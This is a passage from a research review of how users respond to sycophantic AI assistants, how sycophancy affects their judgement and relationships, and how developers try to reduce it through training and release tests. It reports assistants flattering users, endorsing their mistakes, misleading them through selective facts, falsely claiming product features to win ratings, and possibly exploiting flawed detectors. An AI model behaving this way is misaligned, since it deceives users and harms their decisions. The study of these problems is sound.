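Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment on five-point scales. About 65% of the time, participants said they would use the same chatbot again, and extra sycophancy lowered this by 1.5 percentage points. That drop was only marginally significant, but the estimate is precise enough to rule out anything more than a trivial increase. By comparison, moving from the older GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 raised stated willingness to reuse the chatbot by more than 5 points.

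None of the chatbots was less sycophantic than the ordinary one, so the experiment can't show whether people would have preferred a more candid assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann don't conclude that people dislike sycophancy as such. They suggest that companies may already give users about as much validation as they want.

To see whether their ordinary chatbot was typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All 54 gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no clear trend since 2024.

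These messages were mostly about economic decisions, so the results may not apply to how models respond to messages about a quarrel or a poem. The results do suggest that competition has not been making models steadily more one-sided.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included the more candid version that Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment lacked. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and one given no special instructions. In the study, 200 people each discussed three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions.

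The table compares participants' ratings with results from a separate test in which a simulated user kept pressing the assistant to accept wrong answers. The ratings used five-point scales, and the table shows how much higher each version scored than the accuracy-focused one, after statistical adjustment.

| Version | Answers still correct after pressure | Respectfulness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
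| Accuracy-focused | 81.9% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants rated the most accurate version lowest for respectfulness and satisfaction, and trusted it less than the ordinary version. But making the assistant more sycophantic than usual did not detectably improve its ratings.

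Naveed and Fain point out that participants never chose between accurate and inaccurate answers, because they gave their ratings after conversations about opinions. The accuracy-focused version may also have seemed cold, although it was instructed to stay respectful. The prompts changed both tone and agreement, so participants could have been reacting to either.

### When agreement makes people suspicious

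Agreement seems to work best when users don't notice it. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Two moved towards the participant's opinion, and two kept presenting both sides. One chatbot in each pair complimented the participant, and the other had a neutral tone.

Sun and Wang found that when a chatbot's tone was neutral, people trusted it more if it changed its position to agree with them. If it also praised them, doing so made it seem less authentic and lowered their trust. They suggest that people accept one friendly signal but wonder about the motive when several appear together.

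A plain-spoken assistant that quietly adopts the user's opinion may therefore gain more trust than one that effusively praises it. This is a problem for anyone relying on users to reject sycophancy, because users are least likely to recognise the form they trust most.

In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) tested a much more obvious kind of sycophancy. One hundred people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT, and the other half used a version Carro had told to agree with whatever the user said. Everyone had to use the assistant for the first question but could ignore it for the next two.

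Among participants given standard ChatGPT, 94% used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 58% of those given the sycophantic version. Sixteen people in the sycophantic group followed the assistant throughout without seeing the correct answers. Fifteen of them still said afterwards that its replies were not reliable or accurate, and twelve said this was because it tended to agree with them.

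But Carro excluded 70 other people from the results. Some had not followed the instructions, and others had used a sycophantic assistant that malfunctioned and gave accurate answers instead of agreeing. Excluding the second group left only the most consistently sycophantic conversations, so the gap between 94% and 58% is hard to interpret. Carro also notes that the sycophancy was highly exaggerated, so we can't infer much from it about how people respond to the milder kind in commercial assistants.

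### Why the results differ

The table sets out what each experiment compared with the sycophantic assistant.

| Study | Alternative | Topic | Reaction to the sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproving assistant | Personal conflicts | Higher ratings, more trust |
| Rathje and colleagues | Challenging assistant | Politics | Preferred |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral and challenging assistants | Personal dilemmas | Chosen by 54.6% |
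| Naveed and Fain | Accuracy-focused assistant | Policy proposals | Higher ratings |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary assistant | Policy proposals | No detectable difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary assistant | 30 decisions, mostly economic | Slightly lower ratings |
| Sun and Wang | Assistant that kept presenting both sides | Self-driving cars | More trust without compliments, less with them |
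| Carro | Ordinary assistant | Factual questions | Less trust |

Whether people prefer a sycophantic assistant depends mostly on what it is compared with. People liked it better than an unusually critical or neutral assistant, but not better than an ordinary one. Naveed and Fain found both results in one experiment, with the same topics and questions. Their results suggest that approval rises as an assistant becomes less critical, then levels off at about the amount of agreement ordinary models already provide.

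The levelling off is less certain than the rise. Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per version, so they could have missed a modest preference for extra sycophancy. The ordinary assistant's satisfaction rating already averaged 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. Conlon and Schwardmann's results have neither problem, because they collected about 10,000 ratings that averaged around 3.5.

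But their extra instruction made the chatbot more flattering as well as more agreeable. If people like agreement but distrust compliments, as Sun and Wang's results suggest, the two effects could have cancelled out. Users might still prefer an assistant that agreed more without flattering more.

If approval does level off, users put little pressure on developers to keep making assistants more sycophantic, but a lot of pressure not to make them much more candid. This would fit the complaints OpenAI received in 2025, first about the flattering GPT-4o update and then about the less agreeable GPT-5.

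#### Personal and checkable questions

People may also want agreement more on personal matters than on financial ones. The experiments that found the clearest preference for sycophancy dealt with personal conflicts and politics, while Conlon and Schwardmann used mostly economic decisions. But the two groups of experiments also compared sycophantic assistants with different alternatives, so either difference could explain the results. None of these studies compared an ordinary assistant with a more sycophantic one on personal dilemmas, which would help separate the two explanations.

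The topic alone is unlikely to be the explanation. Naveed and Fain's participants discussed matters of opinion and still did not prefer the extra sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks also included moral questions, such as how to divide prize money fairly, and their participants were less interested in using AI for moral tasks than for tasks with a correct answer.

Of these researchers, only Carro varied whether people learned the correct answers, by showing the answers to half of each group. In the sycophantic group, participants' stated trust changed significantly only if they saw the answers. This fits the prediction that feedback weakens the preference for agreeable advisors, but the evidence is weak. Each half had only about 25 people, and a significant change in one half but not the other doesn't show that the halves differ.

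Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026) registered a much better test in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*. They planned to have 800 people answer 40 multiple-choice questions, either about English and mathematics or about social groups in the United States, a subject on which many people have mistaken beliefs. For 30 of the questions, participants would also see an answer attributed to an AI system and rate it from zero to five stars.

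Half the participants would learn the correct answer before giving their rating, and the other half afterwards. The software would randomize whether the AI's answer was right and whether it matched the participant's. To give participants a reason to rate honestly, the researchers would tie the ratings to the kind of answers they wanted from an AI assistant.

This design can separate liking agreement from mistaking it for accuracy. Suppose a participant wrongly answers B and the AI also says B. If the participant rates the AI's answer highly before learning that it is wrong, they may simply have believed it. If they still rate it above a different wrong answer after seeing the correct one, they probably value the agreement itself. The earlier ratings would also show what happens when developers train models on the judgements of people who don't know the answer.

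The researchers planned to collect the data in May 2026, but the registry lists no results. An MIT project that LaMontagne describes in *AI Sycophancy* may help with a related question. Its experiments separately vary whether a model shifts its answer towards the user's belief and whether it flatters the user, but the researchers have not reported results yet either.

#### Stated and real choices

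Most of these experiments asked people what they thought of an assistant or whether they would use it again, and the answers had no consequences for them. Conlon and Schwardmann had participants choose between the same chatbot and a different one for a later task. They carried out one of these choices for 1% of participants, so a choice could determine which chatbot a participant used.

The incentive doesn't explain why their results differ from the others, because participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable, even though those ratings had no consequences for them. The incentive was also weak, offering a small chance of a slightly better three-minute conversation.

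How participants chose may matter more. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, participants tried three versions in a row and picked a favourite. In Conlon and Schwardmann's, they decided whether to keep their current chatbot without knowing what the replacement would be like, so someone who mildly preferred the other style might have kept the current one to be safe. This would make any preference harder to detect, but it wouldn't make a preference for sycophancy look like a dislike of it.

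#### Short and long use

People might enjoy a flattering assistant at first but tire of it over time. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in a three-week study that assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

Participants did not seem to tire of the sycophantic assistant. They consistently found it more helpful than the other two groups found theirs, and felt better after talking to it. They also felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks. This feeling grew more slowly in the neutral group, and it was the only one of these measures that rose over time.

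Dropout rates were similar across the AI groups, but participants were paid and, unlike ordinary users, could not switch assistants. The study also lasted only three weeks, and many people use the same assistant for much longer. It therefore shows that the appeal of sycophancy can last beyond the first conversation, but not how long people would keep choosing a sycophantic assistant.

### Effects on people's judgement

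How much people like an assistant doesn't determine whether it misleads them. Experiments on judgement have also produced conflicting results, which again depend largely on what the assistant is compared with.

In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, people who talked to the affirming chatbot felt about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than people who talked to the disapproving one. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The differences were larger in the imagined disputes, and neither a warmer tone nor a label identifying the reply as AI-generated changed them significantly.

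Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. The affirming replies were less likely to mention how the other person might see things, which may partly explain the difference.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a group that received no advice, so the disapproving replies may have caused some of the difference by making people more apologetic. Ibrahim and colleagues ran an additional experiment in which 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. After one conversation, people in the sycophantic group did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people in the neutral group. These measures differ from Cheng and colleagues', but the result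 suggests that the disapproving replies may have caused a good part of the difference they found.

It is also hard to say whether people should have felt less in the right about their real conflicts, because nobody had independently judged those conflicts. The forum had judged only the imagined disputes.

#### Politics

In Rathje and colleagues' first experiment, a control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs, while the other participants discussed gun control with an ordinary, a sycophantic or a challenging chatbot. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group.

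The ordinary chatbot, a version of GPT-4o without special instructions, did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to. The sycophantic chatbot's effects were small, but they came from a single short conversation about a subject on which many people already have firm opinions.

Sycophantic chatbots also made participants more likely to see themselves as better than average in traits such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues did not find this effect when they compared their sycophantic and neutral groups after three weeks of conversations. The conflicting results could be due to differences in the comparison group, the topics or the way the effect was measured.

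#### Decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann's results are more surprising, because the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leaning. Without a chat, people who leaned towards a high answer ended up about 1.03 standard deviations above people who leaned towards a low one. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by about 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth.

In 25 of the 30 tasks, Conlon and Schwardmann's estimates pointed towards the chatbot bringing the two groups closer together. Moral or subjective tasks did not differ significantly from the rest. Of the 249 experts they surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push the groups further apart.

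People with different preferences may have good reasons to choose differently, so moving closer together isn't always an improvement. But on tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think it did this by raising considerations that people had overlooked. Even when 62% of its arguments support the user's leaning, the other 38% may include points the user hadn't considered.

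Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic removed most of this benefit. After talking to it, the two groups were about as far apart as they would have been without a chat.

Participants also became more certain of their decisions after talking to the ordinary chatbot. The more sycophantic chatbot raised their certainty further but reduced their errors less, although the difference in errors was not always significant. An agreeable assistant can therefore leave people more confident and less accurate than an ordinary one does, even if both reduce errors.

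An ordinary chatbot did worse in Batista and Griffiths's number-rule experiment than in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, and the different tasks probably explain much of the gap. In the number-rule experiment, people needed examples that could prove their guess wrong. In Conlon and Schwardmann's, the chatbot could help by explaining a tax schedule or mentioning a risk, even while it encouraged the user.

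Conlon and Schwardmann don't claim that their results apply everywhere. They suggest that sycophancy may do more harm when a question involves someone's identity or self-image, as in politics and personal conflicts. For most people, deciding how many units a fictional company should produce involves little of either.

#### Arguments matter more than praise

Rathje and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Conlon and Schwardmann about the overall danger of sycophancy, but the two papers reached similar conclusions about how it works. In Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme than challenging chatbots did when both gave facts, but there was no difference when neither did. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on people's choices better than agreement did, and that flattery predicted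 it least.

In these experiments, validation made the conversations more enjoyable, while one-sided evidence changed people's minds, so what people enjoy about a sycophantic assistant is at least partly separate from what misleads them. Chandra and colleagues' simulations showed that an assistant could mislead a user by carefully selecting true facts, and the experiments suggest that real people are also influenced by which facts an assistant selects.

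Users seem to have trouble noticing when an assistant favors their side. Rathje and colleagues' participants thought the chatbots that took their side were unbiased, and Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the affirming model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, affirmation had a stronger effect on people who considered the advisor more objective.

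Naveed and Fain found smaller differences. Participants changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-focused version and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one. Losing confidence can be good if someone has just heard a sound objection, but people may not appreciate the assistant for it.

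In a separate study, Naveed and Fain had 198 people write emails and revise them with feedback from one of the four versions. Those who used the accuracy-focused version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one, but their final emails were not detectably better. The task was easy, so there may have been little for candid feedback to correct. Still, the result suggests that blunter advice isn't always more useful.

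### Effects on relationships

Someone who feels understood by an assistant may have less reason to ask a friend. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral assistant, then imagine discussing it with someone they would normally ask. People in the sycophantic group expected to need more effort to make that person understand them and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the situation enough. Both effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations.

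The three-week study found similar changes. Participants generally preferred to ask friends and family for personal advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70.

Ibrahim and colleagues think people compared the assistant with their friends. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by others than by the assistant, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, that gap was only 0.13 points, and a statistical analysis linked the smaller gap to the lower satisfaction. The analysis can't prove that one caused the other, since the researchers didn't vary the gap.

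People in the sycophantic group did not spend less time with others or feel less understood by them. They also showed none of the benefits that often come with feeling understood by another person, such as greater intellectual humility.

A friend who hears about a problem after the assistant has endorsed the user's plan can still object. But people who feel they have already talked enough may never ask a friend, and so may miss an opinion more independent than the assistant's. The study did not measure whether this made their decisions worse.

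## Changing how assistants are trained

Researchers and developers have tried to reduce the influence of user approval at every stage of development, from rating replies to releasing the model. Most of their methods reduce sycophancy in tests, but it is harder to do this without making the assistant stubborn or cold.

### Judging advice after its outcome

In the advice experiments, people mostly abandoned an agreeable but inaccurate advisor once they had seen the correct answers. The equivalent in training is hindsight feedback, in which people rate a reply after learning the results of following it. Real outcomes can take months to appear, and letting people make bad decisions just to collect their ratings would be unethical. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore used simulated outcomes.

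The main example is a shopping assistant that can see the features and prices of three products, which the customer has to ask about. A large language model played the customer. In the ordinary version of the training, the customer talked to the assistant, decided what to buy and judged the service straight away. In the hindsight version, the customer found out whether the product met their needs before judging the service. That outcome didn't depend on what the assistant had claimed, so the assistant gained nothing by raising false hopes.

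During training on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their decisions fell. One model trained this way learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. When trained on hindsight ratings instead, the same model correctly stated that none of them did.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one version or the other. They scored each decision from −1, for buying something that lacked the required feature, to 1, for buying the cheapest suitable product. Buying nothing scored 0.

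| | Training on immediate ratings | Training on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Right after the chat, people gave both assistants similar satisfaction ratings. A developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to choose the honest assistant.

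The method had much less effect on sycophancy in the usual sense. On the sycophancy part of a standard benchmark, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685. Hindsight training reduced this to 0.667, and training on immediate ratings raised it to 0.700. The effect was probably small because the customers in the shopping task had needs but no mistaken opinions for the assistant to endorse.

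Simulation also works best when the outcome is easy to specify, such as whether a television has a certain feature. If someone asks whether to leave their partner, the simulator has to use that person's account to predict what would happen, and the prediction may repeat their mistakes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events will need more elaborate simulations.

### Changing who judges

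A developer could still use immediate ratings but collect them from people with less reason to want agreement, such as experts who did not ask the question. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) tested what such judges prefer, though it did not train a model this way. The 161 participants had jobs that involve giving advice, and included teachers, therapists and human resources staff. They read posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline and rated four replies to each without knowing the source. Two replies came from Reddit users, one from GPT-4o and one from GPT-5.

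On average, these judges rated GPT-4o slightly above GPT-5 for effectiveness, clarity, supportiveness and fit with the person's situation, and were slightly more willing to ask it again. They rated GPT-5 better only on sycophancy, because they found its replies a little less focused on pleasing the person. The two models tied when the judges ranked the replies overall, and GPT-4o ranked higher, though not significantly, when they imagined the person following the advice for several months.

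New judges may therefore share users' tastes, even if they notice that a reply is written to please. But GPT-4o may also have given better advice. The two models differ in many ways, and nobody checked whether the advice worked. As Kumar and colleagues point out, the judges were experts only in a loose sense.

In a second experiment, a language model edited some of the replies, either freely or by making changes the first group of judges had requested. The requested changes reduced sycophancy but did not reliably make replies more popular. Reddit comments edited this way came last in both rankings. This may be partly because they were shorter, averaging 120 words compared with 317 for the freely edited comments.

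#### Judging by written principles

A language model can also judge replies against written principles. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes how the company used this approach to make its assistant less sycophantic about relationships. Anthropic first had an automated grader examine about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their personal lives. The grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not.

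Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations about relationships, with the kinds of pushback that had led Claude to give in. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed Anthropic's published principles.

Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. Each new model had to continue from those replies as if it had written them, which makes it harder to change course. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other personal topics.

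This is a large improvement on a demanding test. But Anthropic changed many other things between the two models, and says it can't tell how much the new training contributed. Claude models also did the grading, so they could have missed the same subtle flattery in training and in testing. The results of this kind of training also depend heavily on the principles used. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on values such as social harmony became slightly more sycophantic, even though no human raters were involved.

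*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes a training method that needs no outside judge, known correct answers or human ratings. The model answers the same question several times, and a formula called the Bayesian Truth Serum scores each answer by comparing it with the others. The paper proves that a sycophantic answer scores lower than an honest one on average if the group of answers is large enough. In its experiments, the benefit seems to come from rewarding rarer answers. That could backfire on questions where the model usually resists the user's mistake, because the sycophantic answer would then be the rare one.

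### Taking agreement out of the reward

Developers can also leave the judgements as they are and correct the reward model's scores. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from any reply that endorses a user's mistake:

corrected score = score − λ × agreement

Agreement is 1 if the reply endorses the mistake and 0 if it doesn't. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making the assistant more sycophantic than it was at the start. With τ again standing for the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, it is

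λ = τ × ln(average e^(score/τ) of agreeing replies / average e^(score/τ) of correcting replies)

or zero if this is negative. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to meet this condition, theirs changes the result of ordinary training the least.

If there is only one reply of each kind, λ is the gap between their scores. Suppose raters prefer a reply that endorses a user's mistake to one that corrects it 60% of the time. As in the earlier example, the endorsement scores 0.41 higher than the correction. Subtracting 0.41 from the endorsement's score makes the two equal, so an assistant that agreed half the time before training will still do so afterward. Without the penalty, it would agree 98% of the time when τ is 0.1.

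The penalty should apply only when the user is wrong. The table shows what would happen if a developer couldn't tell whether the user was wrong and subtracted 0.41 from every agreeing reply, with the same τ and starting point.

| User's claim | Raters prefer the agreeing reply | Assistant agrees, no penalty | Assistant agrees, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60% | 98% | 50% |
| Right | 55% | 88% | 11% |
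| Right | 80% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

In the second row, the user's claim is correct, but raters only slightly prefer the reply that confirms it, perhaps because the other reply is better written. The penalty outweighs that preference, so the assistant contradicts the user almost nine times out of ten.

A developer who knows which claims are wrong can avoid this, but could also use that knowledge to reward correct answers directly. The developer also needs a reliable way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues point out that an assistant can endorse a view just by choosing which facts to mention, and that an assistant trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

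There is some evidence that penalties work. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* found in 2024 that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made a model less sycophantic when researchers used the reward to pick the best of several replies. Shapira and colleagues have not yet tested whether their more precise correction preserves more of the benefits of preference training.

Even a perfect correction of this kind would only stop preference training from increasing sycophancy. In the models that Yang and colleagues studied, most of the sycophancy was there before that training, so there was little increase to prevent.

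*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) replaces the single reward score with five, for resisting pressure, using the evidence in the prompt, keeping a consistent position, avoiding unwarranted agreement and getting the facts right. An ordinary reward model can't distinguish a model that abandons a correct answer under pressure from one that ignores evidence it should use. Separate scores let a developer train against both faults.

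### Training with and without the user's opinion

A second opinion is most useful when the advisor forms it without knowing what the other person thinks. Consistency training is meant to make an assistant's answers similarly independent, even when the user has stated an opinion.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, recorded a model's answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They then added a sentence in which the user favoured a wrong option, such as "I like answer A", and trained the model to give its original answer anyway. A second version trained the model to keep its internal activity, rather than its words, the same.

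The table shows how often two Google models resisted a user's wrong suggestion, and how accurately they answered the same questions without that suggestion.

| Training | Gemma 3 27B: resisted | Gemma 3 27B: accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash: resisted | Gemini 2.5 Flash: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 67.8% | 81.4% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Same answers | 79.5% | 82.3% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
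| Same internal activity | 80.1% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| Answers from an older model | 73.0% | 79.7% | 81.4% | 66.4% |

Training the models on their own answers helped Gemma a good deal and Gemini a little, with at most a small loss of accuracy. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained Gemini on answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, it became more sycophantic and far less accurate (last row). Gemini's resistance fell to 73.0% with a different method, which trained it to prefer its original answer to the one it gave after hearing the user's opinion.

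An earlier approach by Wei and colleagues used artificial examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on the truth, but it required the correct answers. Consistency training doesn't, so it is easier to apply but can't correct the model's own errors. If the model gets a question wrong without any hint from the user, the training teaches it to stick to that answer. Irpan and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much of what users say.

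The method seems harder to apply to personal advice. A developer can delete "I like answer A" from a quiz question, but someone who asks whether to confront their sister reveals their opinion in the way they tell the story, and the assistant needs the story to answer the question.

### Deciding what to release

If training doesn't remove the problem, the developer can still decline to release the model. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update. It then promised to steer its models away from sycophancy in training, let more users try new versions before release, and expand its evaluations. In its longer account, it also said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if A/B tests looked good.

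Such a rule depends on the quality of its test, and an average can hide the worst cases. Anthropic's overall sycophancy rate of 9% would pass a limit of 10%, even though the rate was 25% in conversations about relationships. Those conversations made up 12% of the ones in which people sought guidance, but about a third of the sycophantic ones.

Tests based on factual questions can also miss the affirmation people get when they ask about their lives. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes ELEPHANT, a 2025 test of how far assistants go to protect a user's self-image. Across 11 models, assistants did so 45 percentage points more than people did. When researchers presented moral conflicts from each side in turn, the models affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of cases. Presenting both sides makes it possible to detect sycophancy without deciding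 who was right.

Subtler flattery may pass even these tests. Sean Goedecke, who writes a blog on software and AI, argues that current tests catch obvious faults, such as always taking the user's side. An assistant could gauge the user's ability and offer interesting criticism that never threatens their self-image. A grader that counts any objection as candour would give such criticism a good score.

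#### What developers say they want

Developers also publish policies on how their models should behave. OpenAI reorganised its policy around five values, including honesty and human agency, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026).

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage relevant to sycophancy, which criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" but also warns against one that decides for itself what the user "really" wants. The assistant should consider how the user might react to information or consequences they have overlooked. For example, if someone might later regret sending an angry email, the assistant can say so, but the user decides whether to send it. This is similar to hindsight feedback, except that the assistant has to anticipate the regret.

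Mowshowitz considers the document solid but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. Many cases involving sycophancy are difficult because an assistant often can't tell whether a user has overlooked a problem or has thought about it and accepted the risk.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new policy also explains how past conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. Using this history could make advice more relevant, but it could also increase sycophancy, as a short user profile did in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test. A release test that starts each conversation without memory would miss this effect.

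### When correction goes too far

An assistant can pass a sycophancy test by never changing its answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tests whether less sycophantic models also ignore good evidence. Models received multiple-choice questions, each with a suggested answer that differed from the model's own. The suggestion came either from the user or from an apparently reliable source, such as an expert or a textbook. On half the questions, the model's original answer was wrong and the suggestion was right.

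| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted the reliable source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 rejected suggestions from a textbook almost as often as suggestions from users. Even if every suggestion it adopted from a reliable source was correct, it must have rejected at least 46% of the correct ones. Sonnet 5 had the opposite problem and accepted nearly everything. A test that looked only at users' suggestions would make Opus 5 seem far better.

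Attempts to reduce sycophancy had a similar side effect. When the researchers told models not to defer to users, the models also became less willing to follow reliable sources, which the instructions did not mention. In open models, disabling a tiny set of internal weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to reliable corrections.

These results suggest that factual sycophancy is partly a failure to weigh evidence. In another test, models followed users' mistakes about equally often whether they expected the user or only a private grader to see the answer. A wish to please the reader would not explain that. Preference training could still have taught models to give users' claims too much weight. The experiments used factual questions, so they are weaker evidence about praise or support in personal conversations.

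The trade-off may be avoidable. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that telling models not to be sycophantic helped only moderately and sometimes backfired. Having them consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite reduced sycophancy to almost zero in six models, without making them less responsive to real evidence. This also takes fewer resources than retraining, although the model has to do extra reasoning before it answers.

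A test for overcorrection has to include cases in which the assistant should change its answer. Yang and colleagues count how often a challenge moves a model from a right answer to a wrong one (regressive sycophancy) and from a wrong answer to a right one (progressive sycophancy). A model that never changes its answer scores zero on both, and the zero for progressive sycophancy shows that it is too stubborn. But Yang and colleagues used made-up evidence for both right and wrong answers, so a model that corrects its answers on this test may be easy to persuade rather than good at judging evidence.

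#### Coldness and lost users

A more candid assistant may also lose users. People rated Naveed and Fain's accuracy-focused assistant the least respectful, and many users protested when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. When Kumar and colleagues asked 148 students which kind of chatbot they would want for a personal problem, only a minority chose a structured, goal-oriented coach over a warm companion or an ordinary chatbot.

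Shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study were no less satisfied when the assistant was honest, but they had no opinion to defend. People accept more easily that a television lacks a feature than that an argument was their fault.

Developers can probably lessen this problem by making the advice more candid while keeping the tone friendly. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, affirming replies had much the same effect on people's judgement whether the tone was warm or neutral. An assistant can therefore be kind to someone who is upset after a quarrel and still ask how the other person saw it.

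## Changing how people ask for and receive advice

Users can change how they consult an assistant even though they can't retrain it, and designers can build some of those changes into the interface. Some changes help people make better use of whatever advice they get. Others lead people to pick better assistants, which also weakens the selection pressure towards agreement. A company with competitors will probably keep a change only if it doesn't drive users away.

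### Before choosing an advisor

People expect to choose advisors for their expertise but then choose enthusiastic ones. One possible remedy is to write down what matters before meeting the candidates. The research shows this gap between predictions and choices, but not that a written list closes it. A list also helps only if people can tell which candidate meets it, and judging accuracy usually requires a track record.

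In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Yuan Chang Leong and Jamil Zaki describe three experiments on what people believe about advisors' records. Participants predicted how the price of a fictitious stock would move, using its recent trend and tips from financial advisors. Some advisors performed better than chance, some at chance and some worse. Participants encountered each advisor repeatedly but still followed the tips more than the advisors' performance justified.

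Leong and Zaki modelled how participants' beliefs changed and traced the excessive optimism to high initial expectations combined with confirmation bias in learning from results. Participants with the same bias but neutral initial expectations would not have become systematically too optimistic, and those who started too high but learned without the bias would have reached an accurate view.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave participants accurate expectations about each advisor at the start, and the excess optimism disappeared. In the third, participants instead saw inflated star ratings from an earlier group and became even more optimistic than that group.

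Someone who picks an assistant by its popularity is relying on the same kind of rating. Leong and Zaki recommend publishing figures on advisors' performance instead. Their experiments measured how much people followed advisors, so they don't show that published figures would change which advisor people pick. But in Jaquiery and Yeung's experiments, people moved to the more accurate advisor once they had seen the right answers.

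A company can choose which of its assistant's scores to publish, and will readily publish the good ones. Scores from an outside body would be more useful, though that body would struggle to measure accuracy on personal questions, where users most need the help.

### Asking without revealing a preference

An assistant can't echo an opinion the user hasn't revealed. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) found that people often reveal their opinions unintentionally. Their 21 studies, with 9,906 participants, began with what people type into a search engine.

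In the first study, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as caffeine, nuclear energy and crime, and wrote a search term to learn more. Between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned one way, depending on the topic, and they tended to lean towards what the person already believed. The correlations were weak, at 0.13 to 0.24, but the figure was 0.34 when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of those people said they had written their search term to confirm a belief.

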